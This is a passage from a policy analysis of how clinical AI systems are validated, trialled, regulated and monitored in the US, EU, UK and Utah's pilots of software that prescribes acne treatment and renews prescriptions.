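Another option is to repeat a randomised comparison, either by switching the alerts off for a month each year in randomly chosen wards or by randomising wards whenever a hospital group installs a new version. This avoids mixing patients with and without alerts on the same ward, but it disrupts routines, and a group with few wards would learn little from each round. Staff who have come to depend on the alerts may also do worse without them than they did before the system was introduced, which would make the system look more useful than it is.

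### Whether withholding an alert is ethical

The obvious objection is that the hospital deliberately hides a warning about a patient. In the first Kenyan study, one patient died after the software had generated red warnings that the clinician could not see.

The objection to withholding an alert is weak if no trial has shown that the alert helps, because the hospital does not know whether withholding it harms or protects the patient. In the trial of kidney-injury alerts, patients at the two non-teaching hospitals fared worse when their doctors received the alerts.

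The objection to withholding alerts is much stronger once a good trial has shown that the system saves lives. If CONCERN prevents one death per 300 patients, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year that withheld it from 1,000 of them would have about three more deaths a year. Withholding could help prevent a larger loss, because a hospital that misread falling accuracy and switched off the whole system would have about 33 more. But the hospital can reduce that risk in other ways, such as refusing to switch off a proven system on accuracy figures alone. Routine withholding therefore seems justified for unproven alerts but not for proven ones, unless a new version or a major change in care has made the old trial a poor guide.

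As a compromise, the hospital can withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, and always show the most urgent ones. It then can't learn how patients with the highest scores would fare without an alert. Whichever scheme the hospital chooses, an independent committee should approve it, set a limit on acceptable harm and decide in advance when to stop the scheme.

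### Monitoring and validation where a model is already in use

Monitoring cannot replace a trial, because good and bad models can produce the same accuracy figures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial to find out whether a model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that randomised trials are the best test, but warn that they can be expensive or unethical.

Feedback also affects external validation if the hospital that supplies the patients already uses the model. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model's predictions apply to care without the model, so they may no longer be accurate once it prompts effective treatment. The model can also appear more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts orders that count towards the diagnosis.

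Feedback does not explain every poor result, however. Epic's first sepsis model had a PPV of 7.6% while it was live at Harris Health. If the PPV would have been 15% without treatment, then treatment must have prevented about half of the sepsis cases that the alerts correctly predicted. This is implausible, because half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

A hospital's existing model can also distort the test of a new one. If staff act on the old model's alert and save a patient whom the new model also flags, the new model appears to have raised a false alarm. Validators should therefore report which models were live and what staff did in response. Where possible, they should use data from patients treated before the hospital switched on any of these models, or on wards that never used them, though older records may not reflect current care.

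## What regulators and hospitals require

No major regulator requires all three kinds of evidence for every clinical AI system. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a manufacturer can usually sell a system without a randomised trial, and some software needs no review. Hospitals can ask for more evidence, but many lack the staff to check the evidence they receive.

### How AI devices reach the US market

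Under FDA rules, much of the software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment counts as a medical device. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new fracture detector might do this by matching an older one's sensitivity and specificity on a set of past X-rays. If no suitable predicate exists, the manufacturer of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo pathway, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

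FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list (96%) had been cleared through 510(k). The list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) review but does not always require them. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, manufacturers reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of these devices and relied on their similarity to a predicate, the older device used for comparison. They reported an analysis of past patients for another 68.6% and a formal clinical trial for 8.6%. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, so a whole family of products can depend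 on one early test.

### What the public record shows

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023.

| Reported for the device | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 | 53% |
| Sample size | 323 | 47% |
| Location of study sites | 127 | 18% |
| At least some prospective data | 53 | 8% |
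| Participants' demographic characteristics | 31 | 4% |
| Randomised trial | 6 | 1% |

Without knowing the study sites, nobody outside the FDA can tell whether a test was an external validation, so the share of externally validated devices is unknown. The samples were also small, with a median of 300. If 10% of a sample that size had the disease, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

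Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device on the list up to December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, 12 to posted results and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three trials had a patient outcome as their main measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

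The title overstates the finding. The researchers took trial numbers mainly from the FDA's own summary pages, so they missed trials that those pages do not mention. Transpara, the software used in the MASAI mammography trial, has FDA clearance, but the census apparently leaves MASAI out, since it lists no trial held in a single country other than the United States. The figures better measure how rarely the clearance record mentions a trial. Even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes as the census found, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

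### Recalls

Thin evidence matters partly because some cleared devices turn out to have faults. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Lee and colleagues of 950 devices, 6% of which were recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. A silent test or a small prospective study might have caught faults that appeared so early.

It is hard to show that missing validation causes recalls. Nearly all AI devices have not been tested in a trial, so nearly all recalled devices will not have been either, even if trials make no difference. A fair comparison needs the recall rate among devices with good evidence, but too few such devices exist to estimate it well. Widely used devices also have more chances to reveal a fault, so a high recall rate can partly reflect wide use. A recall usually follows a fault that somebody noticed, so a model that slowly loses calibration may never be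 recalled.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite Epic's first sepsis model as a warning. But hospitals used that model without FDA clearance, so it is better evidence about software that the FDA has not reviewed.

### Changes after clearance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again. This discourages the updates that a drifting model needs. Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to agree on changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance, which it reissued in August 2025, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

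For example, the maker of a fracture detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol might let the company release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above 90% and specificity above 85% on a fixed test set that included images from every scanner. The company could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change the device's purpose.

Such a plan makes repairs quicker but covers only changes that someone foresaw. It usually tests accuracy, so an update could pass the protocol and still send many more alerts to a particular hospital.

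The FDA has fewer requirements for how a device performs once it is in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on ways to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect drift. It can require surveillance for particular products and it collects reports of malfunctions and injuries, but it does not generally require manufacturers to publish how accurate their devices are at the hospitals that use them.

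### Software that escapes review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from FDA regulation. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information that clinicians would normally discuss or use.
- It supports or advises a health professional and does not direct them.
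- The professional can independently review the basis of the advice, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Transpara could not qualify as exempt from device rules because it analyses images. A program that compares a doctor's typed notes with published guidelines might qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law. For example, it said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software for offering a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

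The last condition for exemption matters most, and it concerns what a clinician could do rather than what clinicians do in practice. In the Kenyan clinics, officers often kept AI Consult's harmful advice in their final notes, although they could have rejected it. The FDA requires no evidence for exempt software.

The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, which includes systems built on language models. Any such system in an American hospital is therefore either outside the FDA's rules or in use without its authorisation. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) describes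 further AI guidance as a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

A separate federal rule covers models inside electronic record systems. Since January 2025, vendors of certified systems have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including how it was tested on outside data and how the vendor monitors it. The rule does not require testing, since vendors can state that the information for several items is missing. A hospital could still learn from a blank entry that no external validation existed. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should require the same information in their contracts.

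### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can carry a CE mark. The manufacturer must present clinical evidence. Except for the riskiest devices, this can often come from published literature and tests on past patients' data. Prof. Valmed, the language-model system for doctors, received its mark before results were available from the trial that found no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

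The regulation has stronger requirements for what happens after a device is sold. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds to these duties. It classes AI devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk. Their makers must systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout each system's life. Hospitals must monitor the system according to its instructions, tell the provider about risks, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. European law firmly requires surveillance after launch, but not a randomised trial. Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, describe a development framework that includes both, with randomised trials at launch and surveillance afterwards, which is close to Yuan's sequence.

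The Act's original timetable applied these high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. These proposals may since have been adopted or changed. During a delay, manufacturers would still have to monitor their devices under the Medical Device Regulation. The delay would mainly postpone the new duties of hospitals, which hold the outcome data that manufacturers often lack.

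### The United Kingdom

British screening programmes come closest to meeting Yuan's demand. According to Health Education England guidance last reviewed in April 2023, the UK National Screening Committee requires external validation of AI for screening and, in certain circumstances, further clinical evaluation. In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening that is to include nearly 700,000 women.

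General approval has required much less. When Health Education England wrote its guidance, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explicitly required only internal validation. Manufacturers could infer a need for external validation from the rules on clinical evaluation, but it did not have to be done independently, and software did not need a prospective study. NHS buyers said that many companies presented their regulatory certificate as proof that the product worked, which the buyers considered inadequate.

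The MHRA has been changing its rules since then. Stricter surveillance requirements took effect in June 2025, with shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Through its AI Airlock programme, the agency works with companies to find out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. It also says it intends to move many software products out of the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own devices. Those products would then need an independent assessment, though not necessarily a trial.

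### What hospitals check for themselves

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated one for bias. So about a quarter of all the hospitals were using models without having checked their accuracy locally.

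These figures probably overstate how much hospitals evaluate their models. The respondents reported on themselves, and a hospital that had looked at one model once could count as having evaluated its models. Many hospitals would also have too few patients in each group to detect bias if they looked for it, as the arithmetic of silent tests showed.

Hospitals with high profit margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test models locally, partly because of differences in staff. A university hospital may have data scientists who can compare a model's predictions with outcomes, while a rural hospital may use whatever model its record vendor supplies. The rural hospital's patients are also less likely to resemble those in the development data. So the hospitals that most need a local test are often the least able to run one. If a rule simply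 required every hospital to validate every model, some would complete the paperwork without properly testing the model.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after deployment, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. It also lets each hospital decide how accurate its AI tools must be.

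Brian Anderson, the coalition's chief executive, said in an interview that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The interview concerned "sandboxes", in which a state relaxes its rules for a company under supervision. Utah has gone furthest with them.

### Utah's acne pilot

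On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne treatment to adults in Utah. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software then chooses from a list of preapproved topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
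| 2 | Up to the 500th | Every prescription, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, afterwards |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, describes reviews at least weekly, then monthly reviews of a 10% sample plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

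The design limits early harm because, during the first stage, a physician can stop the software's gross errors, such as recommending a cream the patient is allergic to. The pilot can also show how often the software refers patients to a doctor and whether patients complete the process.

The agreement target is a less precise test than it seems. If each of the first 100 patients counts once, the software passes with five or fewer disagreements.

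| True rate of agreement | Chance of reaching 95 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

A poor system would probably fail, but a system at 93% would pass almost a third of the time, and one at 96%, the figure Nolla reports from earlier use, would fail about a fifth of the time. Another Utah pilot has a stricter test. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Its software has to screen for suicidality and mania, so a mistake could do much more harm than a wrong prescription for acne cream.

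Agreement is also a process outcome. If the reviewing physicians see the software's choice first, they may approve a treatment they would not have chosen themselves. A better test would have them prescribe from the photographs and questionnaire alone, then compare their choices with the software's. Even perfect agreement would show only that the software prescribes as a doctor would from the same limited information, and both might miss something that an in-person examination would reveal.

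The absence of serious adverse events is also only weak reassurance. If none of 500 patients suffers one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. In the third stage, a reviewer who reads 10% of prescriptions will usually miss isolated mistakes. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong, the reviewer has a 59% chance of seeing none of them. The review of side effects would catch some of these mistakes, but not those that patients never notice.

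Without a comparison group, the pilot cannot show whether patients do better. Acne comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is bad, so many would improve after signing up even if the creams did nothing. Topical treatments often take two or three months to work, but the first stage can end after four weeks and the second after another eight. The state could therefore let the software prescribe on its own before anyone knew whether the first patients' skin had improved.

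A randomised comparison would not be much larger than the pilot. Researchers could randomly assign new users to the software or to a physician working through the same app. After 12 weeks, dermatologists could grade the photographs the app already takes, without knowing whether the software or a physician had prescribed the treatment. If half the patients improved in both groups, about 390 per group would be enough to show that the software was no more than ten percentage points worse.

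That trial would not test Nolla's main argument, which is that patients who face a long wait or a high price will get care they would otherwise go without. To test this, researchers would have to compare access to the app with the usual options, including waiting for an appointment.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the pilot relief from certain state rules for 12 months and specifies that this is not an endorsement. The company may not disclaim liability for harm that the software causes, and it must give data to state-vetted outside auditors. Utah cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled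 no plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot.

### Whether "required" is too strong

The law requires only parts of Yuan's three steps, though it may be that regulators should require all three. The best argument against a uniform rule is that the same evidence is more useful for some systems than for others.

The evidence a system needs depends on how much harm an error could do, how likely someone is to catch the error in time, and what the seller claims. A program that drafts a letter for a doctor to edit may need only a check of its mistakes and the time it saves. A sepsis alert sold as a way to save lives needs a trial that measures deaths. Software that treats patients without a doctor needs stronger evidence than software that advises one, because nobody can catch its errors before they affect the patient.

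Utah is trying to write such distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from November 24 that sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system acts without meaningful review. By these definitions, Nolla's software would be assistive in its first stage and closer to autonomous in its third, even if the software stayed the same.

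Delay can also do harm. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce defends an earlier pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It cites, among other reasons, the public-health burden of patients not taking their medicines. If people run out of blood-pressure tablets because they cannot get an appointment, a system that makes occasional mistakes might still be better than none, and a regulator that counts only those mistakes will overlook the harm to patients who go without.

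Suppose a hospital group is considering an alert that has a 50% chance of preventing 30 deaths a year, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 10 deaths a year. Switching it on for all patients would prevent 13 deaths a year on average (50% of 30 minus 20% of 10). A two-year trial in which only half the patients get the alert would, on average, prevent 13 fewer deaths over the two years than switching it on for everyone.

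If the trial gives the right answer, the group will afterwards use the alert only if it works, which prevents an average of 15 deaths a year instead of 13. Those two extra deaths prevented each year would take six and a half years to make up for the lives lost by waiting for the trial. The software may be obsolete by then, so waiting for proof looks like a mistake if only this group is considered.

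But suppose nine similar groups have already switched the alert on and would drop it if the trial found harm. The gain is then 20 fewer deaths a year across all ten groups, which makes up for the trial's losses in about eight months. A trial can therefore greatly benefit others even when it isn't worthwhile for the hospital that runs it. The calculation also depends on the chance of harm, which is hardest to estimate for the systems with the least evidence.

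The case for flexibility is weaker if provisional decisions become permanent, and low-risk labels tend to last because of how 510(k) works. When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo pathway, it also sets the device's risk class, and later products can use the device as a predicate for 510(k) clearance. If the FDA judges the first device too leniently, many others can be cleared on the same basis. Of the 691 devices in the study of benefit and risk, 20 received De Novo authorisation and 668 received 510(k) clearance.

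Computer-aided detection in mammography had been FDA-approved for 17 years, and Medicare had paid extra for its use for 13, before the largest comparison found no gain in accuracy.

Utah's pilot of AI-driven prescription renewals began in January 2026 with 192 drugs, and physicians were to review the software's output for the first 250 patients (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

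The pilot continued, and the first results did not settle the dispute. TechTarget reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, and that physicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. But those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. Agreement on the day of renewal does not show whether renewals caused the slow harm that worried the board, or whether patients missed fewer doses, which was the state's reason for the pilot. Testing either claim requires a comparison group.

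Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". By November, Utah had published a draft of a permanent law, almost a year before the acne pilot is due to end. Besides making the pilots permanent, the draft would hold companies responsible as providers and leave patients free to sue for malpractice. Utah's officials also consulted the medical board before the acne pilot. Still, the state is writing general rules for autonomous systems before it has evidence that any of them improves patients' health.

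A reasonable compromise is to allow early use but make permission expire. Utah's agreements end after 12 months unless the state extends them, but they don't require the company to produce a result by then. A regulator could, for example, approve an alert for two years based on external validation and silent tests. The approval would end automatically unless a randomised study of a named outcome had finished, so the company would bear the risk of delay.

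### Who should pay for each step

Companies have good reasons not to pay for trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward FDA clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not they improve outcomes. The 510(k) process weakens the incentive further, because when one company spends millions on a trial that improves the standing of its type of product, a competitor can claim equivalence without running its own. British developers told Health Education England that trials cost too much and take too long.

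The developer should pay for external validation, because it is part of finding out whether the product works. But the developer should not choose the data. Hospitals could supply records to an independent laboratory that runs the frozen model for a fee and publishes every result, so that the developer could not report only the site where the model performed best.

A silent test benefits both the vendor and the hospital. The vendor should supply a way to run the product with its output hidden, at no extra charge, and the hospital should pay the staff who collect outcomes and choose the threshold. Small hospitals cannot afford these staff, but a health system, a state agency or a group of hospitals could employ one team to test the same product at many sites. Together, the sites would also provide enough patients to estimate sensitivity.

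Whoever wants the answer from a trial should pay for it. A company that wants to advertise that its product reduces deaths should pay to show that it does. Public funders and insurers have more to gain when many companies sell similar products, or when a health service wants to know whether a whole category is worth buying. The British government committed £11 million to the EDITH trial, or about £16 per woman. Medicare already has a way to share the cost, called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for some treatments only for patients in an approved study. If Medicare had applied this policy to computer-aided detection, it would have made the extra payments only for patients in a study of whether the technology helped.

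Monitoring is the easiest step to leave out of the budget, because its cost continues after the purchase. The vendor should pay to track each version across its customers, since no single hospital can see them all. The hospital should pay to measure outcomes in its own patients, and should add that expense to the price before deciding whether to buy. A product that costs $100,000 a year and needs half the time of a $120,000 analyst costs $160,000 a year in total, and a hospital that can't pay for the analyst can't use the product safely.
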